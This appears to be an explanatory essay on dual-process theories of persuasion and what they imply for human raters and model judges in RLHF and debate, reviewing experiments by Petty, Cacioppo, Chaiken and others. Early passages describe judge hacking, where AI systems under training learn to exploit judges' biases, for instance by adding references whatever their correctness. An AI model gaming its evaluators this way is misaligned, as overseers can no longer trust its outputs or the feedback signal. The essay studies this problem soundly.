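# Dual-process theories of persuasion and when source and style cues decide a judge's verdict

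## Two theories of how people are persuaded, and what they say about a judge

Dual-process theories of persuasion, which come from social psychology, describe two ways a message can change someone's mind. People may weigh its arguments, or they may rely on simpler signals, such as the speaker's credentials or the length and polish of the text. Two of these theories, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, took shape around 1980, and both try to predict when people will do each. Psychologists developed them to explain how audiences react to speeches, editorials and advertisements, but they are also relevant to a judge who must choose between two answers from an AI system and cannot check either.

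A rater, a person paid to compare AI outputs, might compare two answers about whether two medicines are safe to combine. Answer A is right but reads like hurried notes. Answer B has tidy headings, a confident tone and a list of references, but it is wrong. The rater knows no pharmacology, but she will still choose one, and her choice will go into a training set.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses many choices like hers. Developers fit a reward model to these choices so that it can score answers, then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which applies the method to AI-generated websites, uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss, under which the log-odds that people prefer A to B equal A's score minus B's. The score reflects whatever influenced the raters, without separating good reasons from attractive presentation. Often a model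 judge replaces the human rater. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) formalises a set-up in which a language model receives a prompt and two candidate responses, writes some text and ends with a verdict. Developers also train on such verdicts, including for open-ended tasks with no answer key, which *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies.

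Debate is a proposed method for answering questions that the judge could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) treat consultancy as a stand-in for the signal from human feedback. They also describe judge hacking, the danger common to all these methods, in which a system under training learns to exploit the judge's biases. In one experiment they cite, training debaters against a weaker model judge made them more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to hack the judge.

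### The elaboration likelihood model

By the mid-1970s, research on persuasion had produced contradictory findings. Attributing a message to an expert sometimes raised agreement with it, sometimes made no difference and sometimes lowered it. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that the effect depended on how much the audience engaged in elaboration, which means thinking about the arguments in a message and checking them against what one knows. Elaboration runs along a continuum from no thought about the content to close examination of every argument. Near the top of the continuum, people take the central route and reach a verdict by weighing the arguments. Near the bottom, they take the peripheral route, in which cues determine the verdict. A cue is a feature of the source or presentation that can change a verdict without anyone weighing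 the arguments.

The central route requires both motivation and ability. Motivation is how much reason the judge has to get the answer right, and it rises when the outcome will affect her personally. Some people also simply enjoy thinking more than others do, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on time, attention, knowledge of the subject and a text she can follow. If she lacks either motivation or ability, she relies more on cues. Petty and Cacioppo discuss a person who cares a great deal and wants to examine the arguments but can't, so she falls back on credibility or a similar shortcut. The rater with the two medicines is in much the same position, and higher pay would increase her motivation but not her knowledge of pharmacology.

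Petty and Cacioppo illustrate elaboration with a multiple-choice exam, a task close to what an AI judge does. A student who has studied relates each option to what he remembers and picks the one that seems most likely to be true, though he may still be wrong. A student who has not studied, or does not care, reasons that "a" is seldom the correct answer, or that "c" has come up twice already. This second student may be concentrating hard, but he is not elaborating, because he does not connect the question to any knowledge of its subject. A study that measures careful judgment by the minutes a person spends, or by the amount of text a model writes before answering, is therefore measuring effort rather than elaboration.

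In the model, one feature can also influence a verdict in several ways. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For teenage smokers who care how they look to their friends, the scenery is relevant information, so it counts as an argument. Non-smokers over fifty may briefly like the brand because the mountains are pretty, so for them the scenery is a cue. Teenage non-smokers may notice only that there are twenty reasons and be impressed by the number.

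The list of references under Answer B can work in the same ways. If the rater opens the articles and finds that they address the two medicines, they are arguments. If she merely sees that references exist and concludes that the answer is probably sound, they are a cue. They might instead increase elaboration by persuading her that the question is serious and deserves a proper reading. Or they might lead her to give B the benefit of the doubt wherever the text is vague. Petty and Cacioppo call this last kind of thinking biased, and contrast it with relatively objective thinking, in which the person has no stake in which conclusion the arguments support. A couple looking for their first mortgage wants the best loan, whichever bank offers it, while parents deciding whether their children are delinquents have a stake in the answer.

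The elaboration likelihood model lets one feature play so many roles that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the difficulty of falsifying the model among the standard criticisms, but also reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter of 134 effects broadly confirmed its central prediction. This prediction, the sixth of the model's seven postulates, is that cues become relatively more important to the outcome as motivation or ability falls, and relatively less important as scrutiny rises. The shift is only relative, and O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, stresses that nobody in this tradition expects argument quality to have no effect on a careless audience, or credibility to have no effect on a careful one.

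The seventh postulate, that opinions formed by the central route last longer and better resist counter-argument, matters less for a judge of AI outputs. Her verdict enters the data at once, and it has the same effect on training whether or not she would still defend it a week later.

### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently drew a similar distinction. In her terms, systematic processing is the effortful weighing of arguments, and heuristic processing is the use of learned rules such as "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" or "argument length equals argument strength". According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood's *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, the main difference from Petty and Cacioppo's model is that both modes can run at once. A judge who is examining the arguments may still be influenced by the source.

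The model includes three hypotheses about what happens then. The additivity hypothesis is that a cue pointing the same way as the arguments adds to their effect. The attenuation hypothesis is that a cue loses some or all of its influence when careful reading contradicts it. The bias hypothesis is that a cue can shape what the judge expects of the arguments and so change how she reads them, especially when they are ambiguous.

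Chaiken's account of when people stop thinking is also more specific. Under its least-effort principle, people prefer the mode of processing that takes less effort, other things equal. But under its sufficiency principle, they also want to reach a certain level of confidence before they settle, called the sufficiency threshold, which depends on the situation. A person tries the easier mode first and turns to systematic processing only if the cues leave her below the threshold. She then keeps working, as far as her ability allows, until she reaches it. So one can make someone read more carefully by raising the confidence she wants, for instance by telling her that the decision has consequences, or by lowering the confidence she has.

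A 1991 experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the principle by varying how important the task was and whether the cue agreed with the content of the message. People with an important task processed the message systematically whether or not the two agreed. People with an unimportant task did so only when the cue and content clashed, as one would expect if the clash had lowered a confidence that was otherwise sufficient. When the two agreed, they mostly let the cue decide. So even an indifferent rater can be prompted to read carefully, but only if she takes in enough of the content to notice the clash. In a field she does not know, she may not recognize a confidently stated error as a clash.

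Both theories first assumed that people want to be right. Later versions of Chaiken's model added the wish to defend a position one already holds and the wish to make a good impression. In an experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students expected to discuss an election-broadcasting rule with a partner whose opinion they knew. Some had first read stories that primed them to look for a valid opinion, and others had read stories that primed them to get along with people. Both groups listed about the same number of thoughts about a balanced essay on the subject, but the second group's thoughts and final opinions leaned towards the partner's view. More thinking does not correct a verdict if the thinking is biased towards one side.

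O'Keefe argues that following cues is still often rational, because nobody can examine everything, experts do tend to know more, and a procedure can be worth using even though it sometimes fails. A rater who prefers answers with references may well do better than chance if references usually accompany correct answers. Training a system on her verdicts can undermine that condition. If references win her approval whether or not the answer is right, training rewards the system for adding them everywhere, and a rule that worked on ordinary writing no longer helps her identify correct answers.

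### How polish can end the reading early

Polish can act as a cue that tips the judge towards the better-presented answer. The sufficiency principle suggests that it can also make the judge stop reading sooner. To use invented numbers, suppose the rater wants to be 80 percent sure of her preference before she moves on. After a first look at two scrappy answers, she is only 55 percent sure, so she goes back to the arguments. After a first look at a fluent, orderly answer, she is already 80 percent sure, so she makes her choice without rereading, even though she has learned nothing about the medicines from the polish.

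A study by Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken, again as Chaiken and Ledgerwood report it, offers some evidence that a cue can close the gap in this way. Students with a vested interest in a campus issue saw a poll of their fellow students and then a set of arguments. A poll that went against their interests appeared to lower their confidence, and they worked through the arguments, though in a biased way. After a poll that favored their interests, they seem to have felt no need to work through the arguments, and their interests directly influenced their opinions. The parallel with a rater is only partial, because these students had a side to defend and a rater usually doesn't.

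*The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing* (Garcia-Marques and Mackie, 2001) bears more directly on polish because it concerns how easily people take in a text. Garcia-Marques and Mackie argue that material that is easy to take in feels familiar, and that this feeling signals that close analysis is unnecessary. In their first experiment, 120 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were given a message against government controls on industry to reduce acid rain. Half got a version with strong arguments and half a version with weak ones. Before reading it, some heard it on tape once, twice or four times while rating superficial features such as the pitch of the voice or the sound quality. Others did not hear it. Everyone then read the message at their own pace and gave an opinion.

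Students who were new to the message responded differently to its strong and weak versions, but even one earlier hearing was enough to remove the difference. Average reading time fell from 68 seconds with no earlier hearing to 61 seconds with four, a decline that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a judge can spend the normal time on a text and still fail to tell good arguments from bad.

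The statistical support for that first result is thin. The key comparison gave t = 1.74 and a reported p below .043, which is one-sided; the ordinary two-sided test would give about .085. Judging the pitch of a voice might also have put people in a superficial frame of mind, which would explain the result. To test this, Garcia-Marques and Mackie ran a second experiment in which the tape played as background noise while students formed an opinion about a different message, and they found the same pattern. But both experiments used repetition, and on a topic that the students did not care much about. The idea that polish would have the same effect is an inference with three steps: good prose is easy to process, ease feels like familiarity, and familiarity lowers scrutiny. The inference is plausible, but these experiments tested only the later steps.

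If the inference holds, a judge may stop reading earlier when both answers are equally polished, as the outputs of two modern language models tend to be, than when both are plainer. She may then be worse at telling the right answer from the wrong one. A researcher who looks for a preference for the more polished answer will not detect this, because polish gives neither side an advantage.

### The signature of the theories

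A formula makes it easier to say what would count as evidence. The notation is introduced here as a convenience and comes from neither theory:

logit P(choose A) = a + q(E) × (difference in argument quality) + c(E) × (difference in cues)

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the judge picks Answer A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Both differences are A's value minus B's. E is elaboration, and q(E) and c(E) are the weights the judge gives to arguments and to cues at that level of elaboration. The constant a is any lean towards A that is unrelated to arguments or cues, such as a habit of preferring whichever answer comes first. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* deals with this habit by having its model judge decide every pair twice, once in each order. Cues dominate when the third term is larger than the second in absolute value.

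In a made-up example, answer A is one unit better in its arguments, answer B is one unit better in its cues, and the judge has no lean either way. A hurried judge might have q = 0.3 and c = 0.9. The sum is then −0.6, and she picks A, the better-argued answer, 35 percent of the time. For a careful judge comparing the same two answers with q = 1.2 and c = 0.3, the sum is +0.9, and she picks A 71 percent of the time.

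This change in the weights is the theories' distinctive prediction. As elaboration rises, the argument effect (the change in the verdict when strong arguments replace weak ones and the cues stay fixed) should grow, and the cue effect (the change in the verdict when a cue changes and the arguments stay fixed) should shrink. Chaiken's model qualifies the prediction about cues, since under its additivity hypothesis a cue can still influence a careful judge when it agrees with the arguments. The bias hypothesis does not fit the formula as written, because the cue changes the quality that the judge perceives and so enters through the second term. If polish leads the judge to stop reading early, E itself also depends on the cues.

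Linearity is also a simplification. *JudgeProfile (2026)* fits a logistic model of the same general kind to the attributes that judges prioritise, but warns that judges may not combine attributes by adding them up, and may weigh them differently from one query to the next.

A cue effect on its own does not show the signature. If raters prefer longer answers, they may be skimming, they may have read every word and concluded that the longer answers were more thorough, or the longer answers may in fact have been better. Even a well-controlled experiment, with identical arguments under different names, establishes only that c is above zero at those raters' level of elaboration. Whether cues "dominate" in a single study also depends on the sizes of the differences in cues and in argument quality. If the sources are a Nobel laureate and an anonymous forum user, and their arguments are barely distinguishable,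 the source will probably have the larger effect at any level of care.

A proper test also varies elaboration, through motivation or ability, and crosses it with both the arguments and the cue. Chaiken (1980) came close in one of her first experiments. Some people received five arguments from an unlikable communicator, and others received one argument from a likable communicator. When the issue mattered little to them, the likable communicator with one argument changed their opinions significantly more. When it mattered a lot, the five arguments did slightly better. This reversal is what the theory requires, but the result for careful judges is weak. The five arguments could also have persuaded people by their number alone, since Chaiken's own list of heuristics includes the amount of argument as a possible cue.

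A study can also appear to show the signature because its careful judges are nearly always right. Suppose a cue is worth 0.5 on the logit scale. If the arguments are evenly balanced, it moves the judge from 50 to 62 percent. If good arguments have already brought her to 95 percent, the same cue moves her only to 97. The cue effect falls from 12 percentage points to 2, although c has not changed.

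O'Keefe points out that researchers in this tradition defined argument quality by testing messages on people who were thinking carefully. They called a message strong if it drew mostly favourable thoughts, without applying any independent standard of reasoning. The strong messages do look better by ordinary standards, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources, but a large argument effect in these experiments means only that people responded to what persuades attentive readers. Someone overseeing an AI system needs to know whether the judge picked the true answer, and these experiments don't measure that, because attentive readers can be persuaded of something false.

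A clean result would not settle how the judge reaches a verdict either, since Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, explain the same findings with one process instead of two. And the theories describe human audiences. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) leaves to future work an experiment in which people and AI systems try to persuade targets while the researchers control which route those targets take. The classic version with human persuaders dates from 1981, when Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman asked students to judge a proposal for a compulsory exam and varied the arguments, the source and the students' own stake in the outcome.

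## Students judging an exam proposal: what low motivation does

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 undergraduates a recorded case for requiring seniors at the University of Missouri to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. As a cover story, the researchers told the students that a new chancellor wanted recommendations on university policy, that several groups had recorded statements for possible use on campus radio, and that their task was to rate the broadcast quality of one recording. The researchers then asked for the students' own opinions of the exam, on the pretext that personal views might affect the ratings.

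The experiment had eight versions, with about 18 students in each. Half the students read beforehand that the changes would take effect the following year, when the exam could apply to them, and half read that the changes were ten years away. Half learned that the recording came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and half learned that the report was by a class at a local high school. The same man read every version aloud. The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, and the two sets were equal in length. One of the strong arguments was that such exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. One of the weak ones was that a friend of the author had had to take the exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

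Readers in a pretest found the two texts equally easy to follow, and everyone heard the recording at the same pace, so comprehension and time pressure should not have differed between students with and without a personal stake. Petty and colleagues allow that a stake might also slightly raise students' ability to think about the message, because people may have a framework more readily available for thinking about things that affect them. But they expected the ten-year delay to work mainly by lowering motivation.

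### The averages

The students rated the exam on four scales, such as good/bad, and marked how much they agreed with the proposal. Petty and colleagues converted the answers to standard scores, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation of opinion and higher numbers mean more agreement.

| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
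| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to take the exam, the strong arguments average (0.64 + 0.61)/2 = 0.625 across the two sources and the weak ones average (−0.38 − 0.58)/2 = −0.48, an argument effect of about 1.1. Across the two sets of arguments, the Carnegie Commission averages (0.64 − 0.38)/2 = 0.13 and the high-school class averages (0.61 − 0.58)/2 = 0.015, a source effect of about 0.1. For students who would have graduated long before the exam arrived, the same calculations give an argument effect of 0.14 − (−0.195), or about 0.3, and a source effect of 0.325 − (−0.38), or about 0.7.

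The delay cut the argument effect by more than two thirds and made the source effect about six times as large. Both changes are in the direction that dual-process theories predict.

The statistical evidence that low motivation strengthens the source effect and weakens the argument effect is more modest than the averages suggest. The relevant result is the interaction, which tests whether an effect differs between the two groups of students. It gave F = 6.05 (p < .02) for the arguments and F = 3.92 for the source, where the 5 percent cut-off with this number of students is about 3.91. The 95 percent intervals calculated from these values run from almost exactly zero to about 1.2 units for the growth in the source effect, and from about 0.15 to 1.4 units for the fall in the argument effect.

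It is even less certain that the source mattered more than the arguments to the indifferent students. Their source effect exceeded their argument effect by 0.37, but by the same rough estimate that difference has a standard error of about 0.3. Petty and colleagues write cautiously that under low involvement the reverse pattern "tended to occur". The experiment supports a shift in weight from arguments to source when motivation is low, but doesn't establish which effect was larger in that group.

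Another 18 students gave their opinions without hearing a recording, and averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight groups that did hear one scored significantly higher, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam that might affect them. The Carnegie Commission's name did not by itself produce a reliable gain over hearing nothing. Part of the gap between the two sources may have come from students turning against the proposal because it came from high-school pupils, though that drop was not significant either. The comparison group is also a weak baseline, because the researchers recruited it about two years later at the request of the journal's reviewers.

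The students judged the author's expertise by the arguments as well as by the named source. On an 11-point scale, they rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when the report was attributed to the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 when it was attributed to the high-school class. The arguments made a bigger difference, with ratings of 7.6 for the strong ones and 4.9 for the weak ones. Some of the arguments' effect on opinion may therefore have come from an impression that the author knew the subject rather than from a judgement of the exam. The label changed perceived expertise by only about a point, so a more convincing one might have had a larger effect on opinion.

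Petty and colleagues also asked the students to write down the arguments they remembered. The students recalled an average of 4.2 strong arguments or 3.2 weak ones, and having a stake made no difference to the number. Students who remembered more arguments did not agree with the proposal more. The indifferent students had apparently taken in as much of the recording as the others, but it affected their opinions less. That fits the idea that elaboration means evaluating arguments, which a memory test does not measure. The experiment had no direct measure of elaboration, so the researchers inferred it from the pattern of opinions.

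### Why both versions had eight arguments

Chaiken had already run an experiment with much the same logic, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980). Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as switching to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss a different one.

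Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinions by 1.7 points more than two did on a 15-point scale, while the likable administrator changed them by only 0.6 points more than the unlikable one. Among students who did not expect a discussion, the differences were 0.8 for arguments and 1.4 for likability. This pattern matches the prediction, but neither interaction was significant (p = .24 and .25). Chaiken relied instead on separate tests within each group, where the number of arguments had a significant effect only in the first. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without differing reliably between them. Her second experiment, which set five arguments against a likable speaker, did produce a significant interaction.

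Petty and colleagues had a different complaint, that the number of arguments can itself be a cue. Chaiken's involved students might have relied on the number of arguments instead of the speaker's likability, without weighing the arguments themselves. Petty and colleagues gave both recordings eight arguments and the same length so that, in their view, listeners could respond differently to the two only by thinking about the merits of what the speaker said.

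A later experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, from 1984, suggests that they were right to worry about the number of arguments. They varied both the number and quality of the arguments, and a personal stake sharply lowered agreement with a message that made nine weak ones. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, suggest that the number impressed readers who had no stake, while readers with a stake noticed how poor the arguments were.

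Although the two recordings had equal numbers of arguments, they still differed on the surface. The strong one contained statistics and data, while the weak one relied more on quotations, personal opinions and examples. A listener who trusted anything with figures in it would prefer the strong recording without examining the figures. If the statistics had worked as an ordinary cue, they should have influenced the indifferent students more than the involved ones, but they influenced them less. Still, Petty and colleagues had argued that Chaiken's involved students might have been following a cue in the message, and their own involved students might have been doing the same.

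### Razors and celebrities

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, repeated the design with a consumer product. They gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. Some students knew that they would choose a razor to take home and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast. The endorsers were either two famous athletes or unknown citizens of Bakersfield, California. The advertisement contained either strong arguments, such as that the blade gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, or weak ones, such as that the razor floated.

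On a scale from −4 to +4, students who were about to choose a razor rated Edge 3.1 points higher after strong arguments than after weak ones. Celebrity endorsers did not significantly change their ratings. Among students who expected toothpaste, strong arguments raised ratings by 0.9 points and celebrity endorsers by 1.1. The interactions were clearer than in the exam experiment, with F = 18.47 for arguments and 5.94 for endorsers.

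In the razor study, the arguments still had a significant effect on students with no interest in razors, nearly as large as the effect of the celebrities. When the researchers asked how likely the students were to buy the razor, the quality of the arguments affected their answers but the fame of the endorsers did not. So a cue that improves someone's impression of a product may not change whether they intend to buy it. A rater's choice between two answers is closer to an impression than to a plan to buy, since she loses nothing if the answer she prefers is wrong.

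An attempt to observe the students' thinking directly did not work. They listed barely more than one thought each about the razor, and none of the manipulations changed what they listed, perhaps because they had looked through the whole booklet first. An earlier shampoo study by Petty and Cacioppo had also produced a result that was awkward for the theory, since attractive endorsers helped the product equally whether or not the students had a stake in it. The researchers concluded afterwards that the endorsers' hair might have counted as evidence about the shampoo. This explanation is reasonable, and the razor study properly followed it up by using a cue that pretest participants had mostly considered irrelevant to the product. But it also shows how easily researchers using the theory can reclassify a cue as an argument after seeing the data.

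### What "strong" means

Petty and colleagues chose their strong and weak arguments by the thoughts people had about them in a pretest, as is usual in this tradition. O'Keefe objected that this makes part of the theory true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes him as saying that reporting that strong arguments persuade careful readers better than weak ones is like reporting that bachelors have turned out to be unmarried. If an experiment failed to show this effect, the researchers could always conclude that the arguments had not really been strong or that the readers had not really been careful.

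A defender can reply that the two messages are only an instrument. The theory is about when people think, and detecting thought requires two messages that thoughtful people react to differently. If a group reacts to both in the same way, it probably wasn't thinking much. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, similarly says that researchers use argument quality as an expedient methodological tool and not as a meaningful concept, but regards this as a shortcoming.

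The reply answers much of the objection. The definition comes close to guaranteeing only one of the four effects in the exam experiment, the argument effect of 1.1 among students with a stake. It does not imply that this effect should fall to 0.3 when the exam is ten years away, or that the source effect should rise from 0.1 to 0.7. But the reply leaves the theory without an account of what makes an argument good. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann accept this when they describe the central route as "thoughtful (though not necessarily rational)".

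The exam experiment could not show whether careful listeners find the true answer, because whether seniors should take an exam depends partly on what one wants. The question about the two medicines does have a true answer, and to find it the rater has to notice when a claim does not follow from the evidence given for it.

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, argue that "argument quality" in these experiments mixes what they call argument strength, which is how probable it seems that the exam would have a certain consequence, with argument valence, which is how desirable that consequence would be. The claim that the exam raises starting salaries, for example, may be badly supported and still attractive. When they had people rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments on both, the strong and weak sets differed in desirability but not in perceived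 probability. Careful readers might therefore have been responding largely to how desirable the promised results were.

In the first of two tests in *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges analysed eighteen of the exam arguments with a standard set of critical questions, such as whether other explanations for a reported effect are plausible. For the nine strong arguments, 90 percent of the answers were favourable and 3 percent unfavourable. For the nine weak ones, 71 percent were favourable and 25 percent unfavourable. The strong arguments were therefore better reasoned as well as more appealing, and Areni and Lutz's raters had apparently missed the difference in reasoning.

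The second part was an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. The promised benefits of an exam were the same in every version, and only the support for them varied. In the flawed version, grades had risen by 34 percent at a university with the exam, but that university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. A teacher vouched for the improvement in teachers' own abilities. The evidence for higher starting salaries came from one hotel and catering school.

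These flaws made no detectable difference to the students' opinions, even when the exam was due at their own university the next year. With only 15 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, although it would probably have detected one as large as the 1.1 in the Missouri data. The students' written thoughts are stronger evidence, since only two of the 302 mentioned the flaws.

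A motivated rater could behave in the same way with the two medicines. Suppose one answer reports that patients on both drugs recovered faster and had also changed their diet. She may read every word, care about the result and ignore the name at the top, and still be won over by the prospect of a fast recovery. Her verdict would be wrong, although it would show what psychologists call a small cue effect and a large argument effect. More motivation would help only if it made her look for another explanation, and the Nijmegen students did not look for one when the exam concerned them personally.

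### Other laboratories and other kinds of stake

Researchers have given people a reason to care in several ways, with different results. Johnson and Eagly pooled 38 studies and sorted them by what was at stake. In some, the issue touched people's lasting values. In others, such as the exam experiment, it affected a practical outcome they wanted. In a third group, which includes Chaiken's students awaiting a discussion, people expected others to learn their opinion. For each study, Johnson and Eagly calculated, in standard deviations, how much more the message persuaded people with a stake than people without one.

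People were harder to persuade when their values were at stake (−0.48), whether the arguments were strong or weak. They were slightly harder to persuade when others would learn their opinion (−0.17), and the strength of the arguments again made no difference. Only a stake in the outcome produced the pattern that Petty and Cacioppo describe, raising agreement with strong arguments by 0.31 and lowering agreement with weak ones by 0.26. So more motivated people can be expected to give arguments more weight only when their motivation comes from a stake in the outcome. A rater who feels strongly about a political question may use her effort to defend her side. A rater who compares answers about strangers' medicines has no stake in the outcome, and pay does not give her the kind of stake the students had.

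When people have a stake, the argument effect grows by 0.57 standard deviations, the sum of the two figures for outcomes (0.31 + 0.26). The same sum for the exam experiment alone is 0.77. Johnson and Eagly did not expect the results to differ as much as they did between research groups. Studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates, whom they call the Ohio State group for convenience, gave 0.56 for strong arguments and −0.58 for weak ones, a growth of 1.14. Studies by everyone else gave 0.14 for strong arguments and 0.01 for weak ones, a growth of 0.13, and neither figure differed reliably from zero.

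Johnson and Eagly looked for an explanation of the gap between the laboratories but did not find one. Independent student raters saw about the same difference between strong and weak arguments in both sets of studies, so the Ohio State group had not used more extreme arguments. The group may have been better at making people feel that they had a stake, but 40 percent of the studies had no suitable check on this. Or the group may have held back its weaker results, while researchers less committed to the theory published theirs. Johnson and Eagly also point out that they set out to compare kinds of involvement, not to test the model. To test it, they would have measured the effect of argument strength within each level of involvement. That test would be more direct, but it would not remove the gap.

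The evidence also covered a narrow range of issues. Of the 20 studies that gave people a stake in an outcome, 11 used the same issue, a comprehensive exam for college students. The meta-analysis also provides almost no evidence about cues, because too few studies had varied any one feature of the source for Johnson and Eagly to analyse it separately. The claim that sources lose influence when people care therefore rested on a handful of experiments, some with results as close to the threshold for statistical significance as F = 3.92.

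Simply Psychology reports that Carpenter's larger 2015 meta-analysis broadly supports the theory, which makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as the product of a few laboratories in the 1980s. Results could still differ widely between laboratories, because the average can fall in the predicted direction even when only some of them find the effect.

### People who enjoy thinking

Researchers can test the theory without inventing a personal stake for participants by measuring their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy thinking. Participants fill out a questionnaire, then receive a message with either strong or weak arguments. If the theory is right, argument strength should affect persuasion more among people who score high. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported this result in 1983. The test is weaker in one respect than an experiment that manipulates motivation, since people who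 enjoy thinking may also know more or reason better.

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat the result in *Many Labs 3*, a project covering ten known effects, with 2,696 participants from 20 university pools and another 737 online. The laboratory sample for this effect was 2,365. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, participants found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones (F = 79.9). But the difference was not reliably larger for those who enjoyed thinking, and the atlas records the outcome as mixed.

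O'Keefe's suspicion about convenient excuses is only partly justified here. Participants clearly told the strong arguments from the weak ones, so nobody could say that the arguments had failed to differ in strength. But the effect of argument strength was small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variance left unexplained by other factors, compared with roughly 13 percent in the 1981 exam experiment. The messages may therefore have been too similar in strength to show reliably who was thinking harder.

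Petty and Cacioppo replied by listing possible limitations of the replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. They obtained the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the *Many Labs 3* procedure. This is a better response than an after-the-fact excuse, because the revised procedure could also have failed to produce the pattern.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated the new study at nine sites with 1,219 people. Under the revised procedure, people who enjoyed thinking responded more to the quality of the arguments (p < .001). But the revised procedure did not do reliably better than the old one (p = .135), so the first failure still has no confirmed explanation. The effect was also much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated. The interaction explained variance equal to 2.5 percent of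 what the model left unexplained (f² = 0.025, 95 percent interval 0.006 to 0.056), and the earlier estimate lay outside that interval.

In the same units, the two interactions in the exam experiment are about 0.044 for arguments and 0.029 for the source, so the replicated effect is small but roughly consistent with them. Ebersole and colleagues recommend large samples for anyone who uses the method again. If the true effect is 0.025, an experiment with 145 people would detect it a little less than half the time, and an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require more than 300 people.

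## Ambiguous arguments: when careful judges still follow the source

For the experiments on motivation, researchers picked arguments that attentive readers found clearly strong or clearly weak, but much of what a rater reads is neither. *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) added a message of mixed quality and reports that people with good reason to judge it carefully still followed the source. The source influenced them partly by changing what they thought of the arguments.

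Participants gave their opinion of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, the researchers told some of them that only a few people were taking part, that their answers would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told the others that many people were taking part, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. Everyone then read a favourable description of about 450 words, supposedly from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The arguments in the description were strong, weak or a mixture of the two.

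Participants then rated the machine and listed the thoughts they had while reading. Chaiken and Maheswaran measured systematic processing by subtracting the number of unfavourable thoughts about the machine's features from the number of favourable ones.

### What decided the verdict

When the task was unimportant, only the source, not the arguments, affected how much people liked the machine. They liked it better if *Consumer Reports* had apparently praised it, and the thoughts they listed did not account for the difference.

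When the task was important and the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak, people followed the arguments over the source if the two conflicted, as when *Consumer Reports* offered weak arguments or Kmart offered strong ones. If the two agreed, both influenced the verdict.

This contrast between overriding and adding up is less secure than it sounds. When source and arguments agreed, every reader who saw *Consumer Reports* also saw strong arguments, and every reader who saw Kmart also saw weak ones. Only the thoughts readers listed could separate the two influences. Whatever those thoughts explained was attributed to the arguments, and the rest to the source. But people do not write down everything they think, so some of the arguments' influence was probably attributed to the source. This would exaggerate the source effect where source and arguments agreed and hide it where they clashed.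 A source with the same modest influence on every careful reader could produce both results. Chaiken and two co-authors had themselves warned in 1989 that crossing two sources with two sets of arguments is a weak test of whether their effects add up, and had suggested including groups who see no source.

The result for the mixed description does not have this problem, because everyone in that condition read the same text and only the name of the source differed. Careful readers had more favourable thoughts about the machine's features when they believed the text came from *Consumer Reports* than when they believed it came from Kmart, and these thoughts influenced their ratings. The source also influenced their ratings directly, as it did for people with an unimportant task.

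Two details of the method leave some doubt about how this happened. The text was ambiguous because it mixed good arguments with bad ones, so readers who trusted the source may have focused on the good ones without interpreting any single argument differently. Participants also seem to have rated the machine before listing their thoughts, so some of those thoughts may have been justifications for the rating.

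### Why effort does not remove the bias

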